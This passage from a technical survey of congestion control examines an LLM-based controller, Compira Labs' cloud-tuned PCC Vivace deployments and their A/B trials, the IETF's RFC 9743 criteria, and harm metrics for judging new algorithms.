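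Qin and colleagues do not report how long the model takes to reply. A simulator normally stops its clock while it waits for an outside program, so the replies may have taken no simulated time. If a reply took half a second on a real path with a 30-millisecond RTT, it would be based on the state of the network about 17 round trips earlier. A server with 1,000 such connections would also have to pay for about 1,000 model calls per second.

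The results are good when these overheads are left out. On the steady 10 Mbps link, the second design got 9.99 Mbps with an average RTT of 91 milliseconds, compared with 126 for NewReno. After four calls, it settled on a window of 76 packets, the same as BBR used between its probes. On a recorded mobile trace that averaged about 18 Mbps, its throughput was slightly higher than BBR's (17.9 Mbps against 17.6) and its RTT slightly longer (74 milliseconds against 71). The model reduced delay most when compared with controllers that fill the buffer, and BBR already avoids most of that delay with a few lines of arithmetic.

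The wording of the instructions mattered a lot. The model behaved like NewReno, with the same RTT, when the team wrote the rules as formulas, but the RTT fell to 93 milliseconds when they described the rules in ordinary English. In the first design, the model never enlarged the window, and every cut was exactly 50%. Qin and colleagues suggest that it had learned this figure from textbooks. A simpler explanation is that the instructions, printed in their appendix, set 50% as the largest permitted cut.

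When three flows all used the second design, they shared the link reasonably evenly, though not within the 5% that the team claims. They took 26%, 36% and 37% of the steady link, and 42%, 27% and 29% on the 18 Mbps trace. When one of the three flows used BBR, that flow took between 48% and 66% of the link. The model backs off when RTT rises and throughput falls because it can't distinguish a slower link from a new competing flow. The team then told it to probe "like Bbr" when its throughput and window seemed low. On the 18 Mbps trace, this cut BBR's share from 66% to 50% and barely changed the RTT. The team did not test the second design beside Cubic.

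### Rules that a language model writes

A language model can also write a controller in advance, so that nobody has to wait for it during a connection. Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5 a log of the smaller model's decisions and asked it to turn them into an algorithm. The result is short:

- After one or two retransmissions, cut the window by 25%. After three or more, cut it by 50%.
- If the RTT rises noticeably without any loss, cut the window by about 10%.
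- If the RTT is steady, throughput isn't falling and nothing has changed for about two seconds, add one to three packets.
- Otherwise, leave the window alone.

A kernel could run these rules easily, and people can find faults in them before any user's traffic is at risk. Suppose a sender with a 250-packet window on the 100 Mbps path with a 30-millisecond RTT loses three packets and halves its window. It then adds three packets every two seconds, so it needs more than 80 seconds to recover, whereas Reno needs about four. The rules also count an RTT as steady only if it changes by less than about 3 milliseconds. RTTs on WiFi often vary by 5 milliseconds, so a sender there would seldom speed up and would often slow down for no reason.

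Rules this short are also suited to checking with automated solvers such as CCAC. This kind of inspection isn't possible when the model makes each decision live, because each decision then depends on a neural network far larger than Sage's or Orca's. Qin and colleagues don't report testing GPT-5's rules as a working controller, so it is unclear how much of the smaller model's performance the rules would keep.

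## PCC Vivace in production: Compira Labs

Compira Labs, a Jerusalem start-up founded in 2018 by Amit Cohen and the PCC co-inventor Michael Schapira, turned Vivace from a research prototype into a product for companies that deliver video, games and other content. *Unleashing Automated Congestion Control Customization in the Wild* (Cohen, Gloukhenki and colleagues, 2025) describes six years of running it. Several deployments were on content delivery networks (CDNs), which keep copies of popular files on servers close to users.

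The deployments were large. At one CDN, each server sent more than 200 million TikTok videos a day, or about 2,300 a second. Compira also counts more than 20 million game downloads per server per day, but these must be pieces of games, because a server sending at 100 Gbps all day could send only 54 MB per download.

Cohen and colleagues argue that no single controller suits every service and network. Live sport needs low delay, while a 4K film needs throughput. The original Vivace tests support this, since the default constants did well on wired links and badly on a mobile one. Compira therefore kept Vivace on the server and added a second program in the cloud to choose Vivace's constants.

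### Milliseconds on the server, minutes in the cloud

The server picks sending rates within milliseconds, using the utility function

u = α · x^δ − β · x · L − γ · x · (dRTT/dt)

This is Vivace's function with every constant adjustable. The published defaults correspond to α = 1, δ = 0.9, β = 11.35 and γ = 900. The cloud can also change the step size, the starting rate, the highest rate allowed during start-up, the loss and delay at which start-up ends, and the levels below which the sender ignores loss or delay.

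Each connection reports its throughput, loss, RTT and a few other statistics once a second. The cloud groups these reports by type of service and by destination, typically dividing the destinations into 8 to 20 blocks of IP addresses per server. Every 10 to 20 minutes, it chooses new constants for each group. Tuning for each user separately would be more precise, but a single user produces too little data to distinguish a real improvement from chance.

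Vivace suits this arrangement because its constants have clear meanings. An engineer who sees β rise knows the sender will become more sensitive to loss. Engineers can't adjust the weights of Aurora's or Orca's neural networks with the same confidence.

### How the cloud tunes the constants

The cloud treats tuning as a bandit problem, like Mutant's choice of algorithm, except that its options form a continuous range instead of a list of six. It keeps a separate configuration for each context. By default there are six contexts, made up of three eight-hour periods on weekdays and the same three at weekends. For one group of destinations, the algorithm works as follows:

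1. Identify the current context and look up its configuration θ, a list of the adjustable constants.
2. Pick a random direction x, which is a list of the same size with a total length of 1.
3. Compute a nearby configuration y = θ + φ · x, where φ is a small fixed number.
4. Use y for the next 10 to 20 minutes and compute a reward r from the results.
5. Estimate the slope of the reward as g = r · x.
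6. Update the configuration to θ + η · g, where η sets the step size, and repeat.

Step 5 uses only one reward, without comparing it with another, but it works on average. Suppose the cloud is tuning a single constant, so x is either +1 or −1, and a slightly higher value gives a reward of 0.60 while a slightly lower one gives 0.58. A trial upwards moves the constant by +0.60η and a trial downwards moves it by −0.58η. After one of each, the constant has risen by 0.02η, towards the value with the higher reward.

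But each step is about 60 times as large as the average progress per trial, and its direction is random. Cohen and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging several estimates and mixing each new estimate with earlier ones. Vivace's rate control avoids the problem by comparing two scores before it moves. The cloud could do the same, but the network might change more between two 20-minute trials than it does between two 60-millisecond trials.

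Data are scarce for some contexts. At 20 minutes per trial, an eight-hour context gets 120 trials a week if it covers weekdays and 48 if it covers weekends. Tuning more constants takes more trials, so the cloud adjusts only three or four at once. Every few weeks, it tests each constant separately and selects those that affect the reward most.

The cloud's goal is low regret, in the same sense as in Vivace's theory. The configurations it chooses should yield nearly as much reward as the best fixed configuration for each context would have. Following the reward's slope leads to the best configuration only if the reward has a single peak, which Cohen and colleagues don't show.

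### Substitute rewards

The reward depends on what the customer wants. For game downloads, a simple version is throughput minus a penalty for loss. In one example, an extra 1 Mbps raises the reward only if it adds less than 0.1 percentage points of loss. For television, the reward was the average video bit rate minus a heavy penalty for rebuffering, when playback stops to wait for more video to arrive.

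The cloud needs a reward after every trial, but the customer often can't provide one that quickly. TikTok, for example, measures how well its videos play on users' phones, but it sent the CDN these scores only once a day. With a new configuration every 20 minutes, there would be 72 trials between scores.

Compira therefore used a substitute, which it calls a surrogate reward. It compared TikTok's past scores with statistics that the CDN could measure at any time, found the ones that correlated best, and combined them in a weighted sum. The sum included the average throughput of video segments and the median RTT.

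A substitute like this can stop tracking the real scores once a system optimises it. For example, a configuration could raise average throughput by speeding up users who already had smooth playback, without helping anyone whose video was stalling. In the TikTok deployment, the real scores improved too, so the substitute seems to have worked there. It also seems to have worked for a video-on-demand service in the Middle East, where the cloud optimised throughput and RTT, and rebuffering fell.

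### What had to change in Vivace

Compira's first version of Vivace behaved erratically on real networks. Cohen and colleagues explain that academic tests mostly used long transfers in which the sender always had data to send, on paths with a high bandwidth-delay product and fairly steady conditions. A TikTok connection sends short bursts with long pauses between them, often over a mobile network.

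The prototype was too slow because it spent most of its time on trials. Compira describes monitor intervals of about two RTTs (the 2018 paper used one) and two to four intervals per decision, so each decision took four to eight RTTs. Compira made decisions three to five times as fast by treating every rate change as a trial. For example, if a sender with the default constants moves from 50 to 52 Mbps on an empty link, its score rises from 33.8 to 35.0, a slope of about 0.6 at 51 Mbps. The sender then keeps speeding up without separately testing a higher and a lower rate.

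The original always compared two rates 10% apart, while Compira's method compares rates that are only as far apart as the last step. At 50 Mbps, a 1 Mbps step is much harder to tell from noise than the original's 5 Mbps gap.

Compira's sender can also decide on a rate before an interval ends, once it has received enough acknowledgements, such as 50 on a path that returns 100 per RTT. On the 100 Mbps path with a 30-millisecond RTT, 50 acknowledgements arrive in about 6 milliseconds if the receiver acknowledges every packet. The sender may use this shortcut only to slow down, because a mistaken increase could fill a queue that other people are using, while a mistaken cut loses the sender some throughput. Noise in early readings will therefore lower the rate more often than it raises it.

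Even fast decisions are not enough when a link suddenly loses most of its capacity. Vivace caps the size of each cut, so after a drop from 100 to 10 Mbps it needs six cuts to bring its rate below 10 Mbps. At the prototype's pace, this takes 24 to 48 RTTs unless missing acknowledgements trigger its timeout first. Compira added emergency cuts that greatly reduce the rate at once. The triggers are high loss (for example, above 10%), excessive delay, or throughput far below the sending rate when the application has plenty of data to send. Cohen and colleagues set the thresholds so that emergency cuts are rare.

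The opposite problem is having too little data to judge a rate. In Cohen and colleagues' 5G example of 10 Mbps and a 1-millisecond RTT, an interval of two RTTs contains fewer than two full-size packets. The sender now extends such intervals until enough acknowledgements have arrived. It ignores intervals that have few packets because the application had little to send.

Other filters discard outliers. The sender counts losses only when they exceed a threshold and the lost packets are not all consecutive. A brief radio fault often destroys several packets in a row, so this filter removes many misleading readings. But a small buffer that briefly overflows can also drop consecutive packets, in which case the sender would ignore real congestion.

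Cohen and colleagues don't report how much each change contributed, but they say faster decisions and emergency cuts were crucial when an Internet provider limited the traffic.

### The safety layers

A bad trial in Vivace affects one connection for a few round trips, but a bad trial in the cloud lasts 10 to 20 minutes and affects every connection from a server to a whole block of addresses. Compira therefore places several limits on what the cloud can do.

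The cloud may choose only from a permitted range of configurations. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a minimum value for β, the loss penalty, meant to prevent high packet loss and protect other traffic. Halving β from 11.35 would double the random loss a sender tolerates on a 100 Mbps link to about 10%, and many such senders together would cause nearly that much loss themselves.

A minimum β is not enough to keep the loss penalty effective, because the sender balances that penalty against its throughput reward, α · x^δ. Doubling α has the same effect on this trade-off as halving β. Raising the threshold below which the sender ignores loss also weakens the penalty. Compira may well limit these settings too, since it chose the permitted range after controlled experiments, but the paper doesn't give the limits.

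If the reward stays below average, or if loss and delay become unusually high, the cloud returns to a safe configuration, which Compira chose from experience to work acceptably on many networks. Tuning then restarts from there. This protects users when, for example, a route change makes the learned configuration unsuitable. Detecting a lasting drop in reward may take several trials, so the emergency cuts have to handle the first minutes.

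A server that loses contact with the cloud keeps its last configuration and adjusts its sending rate as usual. But the cloud's algorithm controls the return to the safe configuration, so the server can't make that switch during a cloud failure. If the network changes in that time, the server is left with an unsuitable configuration, and its only safeguard is its emergency rate cuts.

All these rules react to Compira's own traffic. The reward doesn't include the effect on other traffic, so if a more aggressive configuration raises throughput by taking bandwidth from other flows, the cloud will select it. The permitted range is the main protection against this. Cohen and colleagues cite the 2018 Vivace paper as evidence of friendliness to TCP, but that paper tested different software with fixed constants.

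### Do Vivace's guarantees survive?

Cohen and colleagues say they chose Vivace partly for its proofs, and that these hold for a range of constants. The second claim is correct for the mathematical model, but it does not mean that flows with different constants get equal shares.

Dong and colleagues proved that senders reach equal rates only for the case where they all have the same utility function, and they gave senders different loss penalties to divide a link unequally. Compira chooses constants for each type of service, so a game download and a TikTok video on the same home connection can use different constants.

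At δ = 0.9, Vivace's contract is so steep that, on a crowded link, a flow with a 10% lower loss penalty than another flow would settle at 2.9 times the other's rate. The rates may still be stable, as the theory also covers senders with different utility functions, but they would be unfair.

The no-regret guarantee allows the utility function to change from one interval to the next, so changing the constants every 20 minutes doesn't invalidate it. But the proof assumes a sender that always follows the slope of that function, whereas Compira's sometimes ignores measurements, makes early decisions in one direction only, and cuts its rate sharply in emergencies. The 2018 software had already departed from the algorithm in the proof. Compira's departs further, and Cohen and colleagues offer no new proof.

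These changes are still sensible. A guarantee of matching the best fixed rate over a long period does little for a video that finishes downloading in a second, and an emergency cut is useful on a failing link whether or not a theorem covers it. The tests and the limits on the configuration are what protect users and other traffic in practice, so the case for safety depends on them.

### The trials

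Compira reports six trials. In those for which the table lists the number of servers, some servers ran PCC and others ran the baseline, all serving users from the same location.

| Service and region | Baseline | Length and size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok videos, a country in South-East Asia | BBR | 4 weeks, over 20 servers at 6 sites | Higher throughput, slightly lower RTT |
| Short videos under traffic policing, emulated | BBR | 12 hours of tuning, 4 of testing | Lower RTT, less loss with the two gentler settings |
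| Television, two Latin American countries | Cubic | A month, one server each | Rebuffering ratio down 24% and 29% |
| PlayStation downloads, North America | BBR | 3 weeks, one server each | Median download time down by over 50% |
| Video on demand, Middle East | BBR | A month, six servers each | Rebuffering ratio down 32% |
| Uploads from a moving car, Asia | Cubic or BBR | Five 30-minute drives | Median RTT down from 228 to 70 ms, median throughput down 32% |

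#### Short videos

In the TikTok deployment, the starting rate, the two penalties and the loss filter mattered most. The starting rate mattered because a short video may finish before the sender finds a better rate. The cloud generally made senders sensitive to delay but tolerant of loss, because mobile networks in that region lose packets for many reasons, while their deep buffers make rising delay a reliable sign of congestion.

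The best settings were different under traffic policing, which some Internet providers use to limit a content company's traffic. The provider typically issues tokens at a fixed rate, and data can pass at full speed only while tokens remain. Suppose a policer allows 10 Mbps, has accumulated tokens for 1 MB, and drops any data not covered by tokens. A sender at 50 Mbps gets everything through for 0.2 seconds and then loses 80% of its packets. No queue builds up beforehand, so the sender has no early sign of the losses.

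On the policed network, the cloud learned to limit the rate after start-up and to react strongly to loss. A fixed loss penalty would have suited at most one of the two networks, which is the paper's best argument for tuning. However, the policed network was an emulation built for a pilot with a large content provider.

The team tuned Vivace for three rewards, called Pacifist, Moderate and Aggressive. All three had lower RTTs than BBR. BBR had higher throughput than Pacifist and Moderate, and Aggressive beat it only at the higher percentiles. PCC did better against BBR on files larger than 600 KB, which made up over 40% of the data. Pacifist roughly matched BBR on these files, and the other two beat it at the higher percentiles. Cohen and colleagues consider this the better trade-off because larger files usually contain higher-quality video.

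#### Television, games and films

In the two Latin American countries, PCC reduced the average rebuffering ratio, the fraction of viewing time that users spend waiting, by 24% and 29% compared with Cubic. It reduced the average time spent rebuffering by 36% and 31%. The bit rate at the 25th percentile rose by 19% in one country and 144% in the other, and bit rates didn't fall at higher percentiles, so the reduction in rebuffering didn't come from lower video quality. In the second country, 31% fewer sessions stayed at or below 270p, a very low resolution.

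The gain for PlayStation downloads also came mainly from slower connections. PCC and BBR had nearly the same throughput from the 75th percentile up, so a user with a good connection would hardly have noticed the change.

In the Middle East, median throughput was 30% higher than with BBR, and the average video started after 2.2 seconds instead of 2.6. There were 28% fewer sessions that spent at least 2% of their time rebuffering. RTTs were lower than BBR's up to the 75th percentile but higher above it, because PCC sent the larger pieces of video faster, which built longer queues. This trade-off is reasonable for films, since the player buffers some video in advance, but anyone making a video call over the same connection would get the extra delay without the benefit.

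#### Cars

In the car trial, by contrast, the car maker wanted low delay for data such as live camera video, so the reward penalised delay heavily. The car uploaded files over LTE while driving on motorways and city roads, and switched controller every 30 seconds. PCC reduced average RTT from 256 to 145 milliseconds. Average throughput fell by only 5%, from 14.8 to 14.1 Mbps, but the median fell from 15.5 to 10.5 Mbps, so PCC was slower than the baseline in a typical second but reached higher speeds in its best seconds.

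The paper is inconsistent about the baseline. It describes a comparison with the car's existing Cubic, then says that the car switched between PCC and BBR, and then attributes the long baseline delays to Cubic. The difference matters because Cubic fills deep mobile buffers, so almost any controller that responds to delay would have a much shorter RTT. Cutting BBR's median RTT by two thirds would be a stronger result.

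### How far the comparisons can be trusted

These trials involved far more real users than any other test of a learned controller described so far, and most measured things users notice, such as stalled video. But this account of them comes from the vendor. Cohen and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their percentages and report no failed trials. More important, an A/B test, which gives two groups of users different software at the same time, can mislead when both groups share a congested link.

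*Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (Spang, Hannan and colleagues, 2021) showed this with ten long transfers on a 10 Gbps link. When one transfer used BBR and the other nine used Cubic, BBR had much higher throughput, but Cubic looked much better when the split was reversed. When all ten used the same controller, throughput was the same with either. An engineer who tested either controller on 10% of traffic could therefore have justified switching to it, even though the switch would not have improved throughput.

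An A/B test measures the difference between two groups while both are present. An operator deciding whether to switch needs to know how performance would change if all its traffic switched. Spang and colleagues call this the total treatment effect, and they call the effect on traffic that keeps the old software "spillover":

total treatment effect = new controller's result when everyone uses it − old controller's result when everyone uses it

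spillover = old controller's result beside the new one − old controller's result when everyone uses it

When the spillover is a loss of throughput, it is close to what Ware and colleagues call harm.

The bias also occurs on production networks. Netflix has two similar 100 Gbps links to one Internet provider, both congested every evening. In a five-day test with about 14 million video sessions, the team limited video bit rates for 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other. On each link, the limited sessions had about 5% lower throughput than the rest, so the limit seemed to reduce throughput slightly. But the limited sessions on the first link had 12% higher throughput than the unlimited sessions on the second. The few unlimited sessions on the first link had 16% higher throughput than those on the second, because the limited sessions used less of the first link's capacity.

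Compira ran PCC and the baseline on separate servers, but their traffic may still have shared bottlenecks. If the slowest link was usually each user's own connection, the two groups rarely competed and the comparisons are probably sound, though PCC could still have slowed other traffic in the same home. If many users shared the slowest link, PCC might have gained some of its throughput by taking bandwidth from the BBR or Cubic servers, and that gain would shrink once every server used PCC.

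The bias can also make the new controller look worse than it is. In Spang and colleagues' lab experiments, traffic with evenly spaced packets got half the throughput of ordinary traffic when the two shared a link. But when all traffic was evenly spaced, throughput was no lower and there were far fewer retransmissions. Compira's software spaces its packets, unlike ordinary Cubic, so the Latin American tests could understate PCC's benefit.

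The TikTok deployment provides some evidence about a full switch to PCC. The CDN's daily scores continued to improve after all its servers had adopted PCC, which would be surprising if the earlier gain had come only at the expense of the BBR servers. But the scores were relative to the average CDN in that country, so they would also improve if PCC took bandwidth from other CDNs' traffic and lowered their performance.

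In the trials with one server on each side, differences between the servers could also have affected the results. Before Netflix changed anything, one of its two links had 20% more sessions with rebuffering than the other, although the equipment was configured identically and most other measurements matched. That difference is not far below the 24% and 29% improvements in Latin America. Cohen and colleagues say that both servers had the same distribution of viewers, but they don't report a period in which both ran Cubic. Chance is a less likely explanation because the results were similar in two countries, and a 20% difference couldn't explain the halved download times for games.

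None of the trials on live traffic measured harm. Compira could have used its existing data to check whether the BBR servers' results got worse as more of their neighbours switched to PCC. Spang and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison during gradual deployments, as well as switching all the traffic back and forth between the two controllers so that the groups never compete. The car trial did roughly this, since only one controller ran at a time, although a queue left by one could have delayed the other's first packets. Neither method shows the effect on other companies' traffic, which would have to be measured too.

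The trials also can't show how much the tuning contributed, because Cohen and colleagues compare tuned Vivace with standard Cubic and BBR, but not with their improved Vivace at fixed constants or with BBR tuned for the same service. For short videos, where the starting rate was one of the settings that mattered most, a better starting rate for BBR might have produced part of the gain.

### What became of the company

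Compira presented its product as easy to install. According to the company's entry for 4YFN, a trade fair for start-ups, the software usually takes less than five minutes to load on an existing server. The kernel version can replace the controller on a running server without interrupting open connections.

The company appears to have closed soon after the paper came out in May 2025. startupim's *Compira Labs*, an entry in a directory of Israeli start-ups, lists it as inactive and dates its closure to July 2025. The directory's underlying record, *Compira Labs · raw details*, still listed it as inactive in May 2026. According to The Org's career profile *Amit Cohen*, Cohen left as chief executive in April 2025 and works for a company that manages electric-car charging. Neither source is a statement from Compira, and neither gives a reason.

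The closure is weak evidence about the technology, because a small company can fail for many other reasons. startupim lists four employees and a government grant of $2.66 million. It is unclear whether any customer still runs the software. Without Compira's cloud, a server still running it would keep its last configuration and continue to choose sending rates, but nobody would retune it as its network changed.

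## The IETF's 2025 rules for new congestion control algorithms

Compira needed its customers' agreement to run its controller on live traffic, but not the agreement of other people whose traffic shared the links. The IETF publishes specifications of congestion control algorithms and has rules for judging new ones. *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms* (Duke and Fairhurst, 2025), published in March as RFC 9743, sets out the current rules. They replaced guidelines from 2007, when the IETF's work on congestion control dealt mainly with TCP. The new rules also cover queueing delay, short flows, real-time traffic and connections that use several paths.

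RFC 9743 is a "Best Current Practice", a document that records the IETF's consensus on how to do something. The RFC Editor's *BCP 133* lists it as the current version. Its rules guide the IETF in deciding whether to publish an algorithm as an experimental specification or a standard. They do not bind a company that deploys an algorithm without seeking IETF publication.

### How Cubic and BBR spread

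Cubic's designers described it in a research paper in 2008, and Linux then made it the default. Cubic already controlled a significant fraction of the Internet's TCP connections by 2015, when the first draft specification reached the IETF. It became a proposed standard in 2023. Google added BBR to Linux in 2016, and many other companies now use BBR. Duke and Fairhurst conclude from these two cases that deployment "is not, in fact, gated by the publication of the algorithm as an RFC".

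BBRv3 followed the same path. Google was already using it for all public TCP traffic from Google.com and YouTube before the IETF adopted BBR as a work item, according to Google's slides for an IETF meeting. Ahsan (2025) noted in *BBR v3 latest status* that the standard Linux kernel still didn't include BBRv3 in September 2025. Google therefore needed neither the IETF nor the Linux maintainers to deploy it. Smaller companies mostly use what their operating system offers, so inclusion in Linux probably matters more to them than an RFC.

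Large deployments now come before the specification. Swett proposes criteria for publishing BBR as an experimental specification that include several deployments at scale, fair sharing between BBR flows, and coexistence with Reno and Cubic. BBR's editors, who work for Google and Meta, would also like data from several Internet-scale deployments before they finalise a major change. A university team with a promising learned controller can't produce such data unless a large company tries the controller.

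Under this arrangement, finding problems can depend on outsiders running the right test, as it did with BBR's first version. In Google's tests, one BBR flow took 40% of a link and left 60% to a Cubic flow, which looked friendly. In *Congestion Safety Audits for Internet Services*, Philip, Seshan and colleagues describe what happened when other researchers added more Cubic flows. With 16 Cubic flows, the BBR flow still took 40%, so each Cubic flow got less than 4% instead of an equal share of 5.9%. The press picked up the story, and Google changed the algorithm. The correction worked, but it came after deployment.

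The IETF doesn't do this kind of checking. Its congestion control working group is not chartered to assess whether a particular implementation complies with existing standards, according to the IETF's *WG Review* (2025). That document contains the proposed charter, which the IETF approved a month later.

### Experimental or standard

Under RFC 9743, an algorithm for general use must start as experimental if its designers have no evidence from Internet-scale deployment. The RFC advises operators not to make an experimental algorithm their default, and to run it only where they are actively measuring it and can turn it off if it causes problems. The BBRv3 draft aims for experimental status, yet BBRv3 is already the default for Google's public TCP traffic. Google can measure its own traffic, but making BBRv3 the default goes against the RFC's advice.

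Designers may apply for a standard directly if they have solid deployment data showing that the algorithm is safe and its design is stable. In both cases, the specification's abstract must state whether the IETF agrees that the algorithm is safe on the Internet and where people should avoid it.

Duke and Fairhurst don't discuss learned controllers, so applying their rules to one requires interpretation. Vivace would fit the rules about as well as BBR. Vivace's sending rate depends on live experiments, but its utility function and its rules for changing the rate are fixed, and a specification could state them in a few pages.

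A frozen neural policy is harder to fit to these rules. Aurora has only about 1,500 parameters, so a specification could print them all. But under RFC 9743, implementations by independent teams are useful because they show whether the specification is ambiguous or relies on hidden assumptions. A team that copied the printed parameters would also copy any fault in them, and one that retrained the policy from a description would get a different policy.

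The rules are least suited to a controller whose settings keep changing. Compira's cloud chose new constants every 10 to 20 minutes, so a month of good results would come from thousands of configurations, and the next month might use none of them. A specification would have to set the range of permitted settings, and the tests would have to cover that range. Nobody could set a meaningful range for thousands of neural network weights that change during use, so the specification for such a controller would instead need fixed limits on the sending rate or window, enforced by separate code.

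### The criteria

The IETF must consider every criterion in RFC 9743, but the criteria differ in strength. MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation, and these words have their formal meaning only in capitals. If a proposal fails a criterion marked SHOULD, the IETF must document whether that is acceptable. The table also lists lowercase "should" and "ought to" as advice.

| Subject | Required | Advised |
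|---|---|---|
| Congestion collapse | Check that the sender backs off when all feedback stops | Stop at very high loss, or slow to one packet per RTT and then further |
| Queues and loss | – | Avoid excessive queues and high loss |
| Flows of the same kind | Consider how short and long flows affect each other | Explore how flows share capacity |
| Existing controllers | Test beside standard controllers; assess starvation | Consider widely used non-standard ones |
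| Real-time traffic | – | Consider coexistence with widely used real-time controllers |
| Queue types | Test queues that drop new arrivals when full | Test other queue types |
| Changing paths | Evaluate route changes and be robust to them | Test large changes in the base RTT and sudden congestion |
| Security | Examine security and privacy issues | Explore misbehaving machines and outside attackers |

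These criteria contain almost no numbers. Duke and Fairhurst leave the IETF to decide how much loss is excessive and how unequal a split may be.

#### Collapse, queues and loss

On a path with a 30-millisecond RTT, one full-size packet per round trip is 400 kbps. If congestion persists even at that rate, the sender should wait exponentially longer between packets. Anyone proposing a learned controller would have to show that its policy can't override this backoff. Orca's policy can multiply Cubic's window by four, so it could raise a one-packet window to four packets when congestion is worst. The simplest solution is a fixed rule that overrides the policy when congestion is this severe.

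Reno and Cubic would do badly on the queueing criterion, since both fill buffers. Duke and Fairhurst acknowledge this and see an opportunity for new algorithms to do better. Orca's results in the Sussex experiment showed that a reward penalising delay does not guarantee that a learned controller will do better.

BBR's first version is again the example of failure. It caused sustained loss when several BBR flows shared a buffer smaller than about 1.5 BDPs, a problem that later versions fixed. A learned controller therefore needs tests with many copies running at once, because a single flow may not reveal such a problem.

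#### Other flows

To test fairness between flows of the same kind, a tester has to decide which flows count as the same. Two Compira flows ran the same software but could have different constants, and therefore very different rates. Tests of a controller that keeps learning would have to pair new flows with ones whose controllers have had time to learn, and old settings with new ones.

Short flows leave little time to learn. A 100 KB download is about 67 packets, and on a fast, empty link a PCC sender can send them all before it leaves its start-up phase and begins comparing rates. Its effect on other flows then depends on its starting rate and the rule for doubling it. The Sussex flows ran for hundreds or thousands of round trips, and results from such long flows can't satisfy this criterion on their own.

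Designers must also test a new controller beside standard ones and assess whether it could starve them. RFC 9743 doesn't require strict friendliness to Reno or Cubic, but a significantly negative effect counts against a proposal. Philip and colleagues summarise the IETF's position as accepting an algorithm once tests show that it doesn't starve other traffic. The rules are stricter than that, because they also cover delay, loss and smaller reductions in bandwidth. Tests also can't rule out starvation on every untested path. An honest assessment of a controller covered by the starvation theorem would include how much jitter causes starvation and how often real paths have that much.

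Real-time traffic, such as a video call, needs low delay but only limited bandwidth. Designers often can't analyse how their controller would affect this traffic, because many widely used real-time controllers have incomplete public specifications. They can run experiments instead, but most tests of learned controllers have used only long downloads.

#### Difficult paths and private networks

Unless a specification forbids use on the public Internet, the IETF must agree that the algorithm meets the criteria on ordinary wired and wireless paths. The tests should cover a representative range of bandwidths, delays and buffer sizes, and that range will change over time. A frozen policy could therefore pass today but encounter conditions outside its training range in a few years. Retraining it would produce a new controller that needs new tests.

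RFC 9743 treats other conditions as special cases, in which the IETF may accept poor results. They include satellite links, very low-power devices, heavily reordered packets and paths whose base RTT changes. Duke and Fairhurst are not entirely consistent, because they list route changes as a special case but also require algorithms to be robust to them. That requirement would be a serious obstacle for Orca, Sage and Astraea, which did badly in the Sussex test when the base RTT kept changing. The advice to consider attackers would apply to PCC, because an attacker on the path could manipulate its trials.

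The rules are much lighter for controlled environments such as data centres, where many of the criteria may not apply. Designers don't need Internet-scale data, and their controller doesn't have to coexist with every other one. They should still list the controllers it can safely run beside and explain how operators would keep it off the public Internet. NVIDIA's RL-CC, which was designed for data centres, would be easier to propose under these rules than Orca or Astraea.

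### Measuring harm

RFC 9743 asks whether a new algorithm could do more harm to other flows than the existing standards do, but gives no formula for harm. Ware and colleagues had proposed one in 2019. If x is a flow's throughput when it has the link to itself, and y is its throughput after a competitor joins, then

harm = (x − y) / x

A flow whose throughput falls from 50 to 30 Mbps has a harm of (50 − 30) / 50 = 0.4. For measurements where lower is better, such as delay, the formula is (y − x) / y, so a video call whose latency rises from 40 to 50 milliseconds has a harm of 0.2.

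Whether a harm of 0.4 is too much depends on how much harm existing controllers do. On a 50 Mbps link, a second Cubic flow would cut the first to about 25 Mbps, a harm of 0.5, so the new controller does less harm than Cubic. The result also depends on the baseline. On a 100 Mbps link, a Cubic flow that gets 30 Mbps beside the new controller has lost 40% of the 50 Mbps it would get beside another Cubic flow. Ware and colleagues propose measuring from the 100 Mbps it would get alone, which gives a harm of 0.7, compared with 0.5 from another Cubic flow.

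Ware and colleagues prefer harm to equal shares for several reasons besides the fact that fairness scores don't show which flow lost. Even Cubic doesn't achieve equal shares, but a limit based on the harm that Cubic flows do to each other is achievable, because Cubic itself meets it. Harm also accounts for how much bandwidth a flow can use. If an old controller could never fill more than 10% of a fast link, a new flow that takes the other 90% does it no harm, although the shares are very unequal.

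Harm also covers delay. Suppose a video call needs 3 Mbps on a 100 Mbps path with a 30-millisecond RTT, and a download fills a buffer of four BDPs. If the call still gets 3 Mbps, the throughput harm is zero. But its RTT rises to 150 milliseconds, a delay harm of 0.8.

An older approach required new controllers to send no faster than Reno would at the same loss rate. With 1% loss and an RTT of 100 milliseconds, the usual formula allows about 1.2 Mbps, however fast the link is. Ware and colleagues reject this approach because it would force new controllers to copy Reno's faults, whereas a limit on harm restricts only their effect on other flows.

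#### How much harm to allow

The formula doesn't determine how much harm is acceptable, and the rules that Ware and colleagues considered can set very different limits. In their example, a large flow takes 75% of the link and a short flow gets 25% when both use the existing controller. If the short flow switches to a new controller, the strictest rule allows it to cause a harm of up to 0.25 to the large flow. The rule they prefer allows up to 0.75, because the large flow was already causing that much harm to the short one.

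The rules also leave open whether to judge a controller by its average result or its worst, and how widely used an old controller must be to deserve protection. The choice between average and worst results is especially important for learned controllers, which can do well on ordinary paths and very badly on unfamiliar ones.

Cubic is more aggressive than Reno, but it replaced Reno as the dominant controller without an Internet "meltdown". From this, Islam, Hiorth and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Is It Really Necessary to Go Beyond A Fairness Metric* that a new controller should also be safe if it harms Cubic no more than Cubic harms Reno. They tested the second version of BBR on real machines, using links of up to 100 Mbps, and compared the controllers on high-BDP paths, where Cubic is most aggressive. BBR's effect on Cubic was at least 1.6 times Cubic's effect on Reno in half the cases,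 and at least twice as large in 38%.

BBR therefore fails this test, although it was already in wide use. The test is also fairly lenient, since it allows a new algorithm to do as much harm as one past replacement did. Islam and colleagues still found harm more useful than a fairness score, but calculating it requires extra experiments to establish the baseline. Testers would have to repeat the experiments involving a learned controller each time it was retrained.

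### Congestion safety audits

RFC 9743 is used to evaluate individual algorithms, but users experience a whole service, which may open many connections at once. Philip and colleagues give the example of Mega, a file-sharing service that transfers a single file over several parallel connections. They report in one passage that a file-distribution service left competing applications with as little as 16% of their fair share, and in another that Mega often left them less than 10%. A service that runs enough copies of an algorithm can crowd out other applications even if each copy shares bandwidth fairly.

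They propose congestion safety audits, modelled on computer security audits. The company that runs a service would do the testing itself, and an audit would have these parts:

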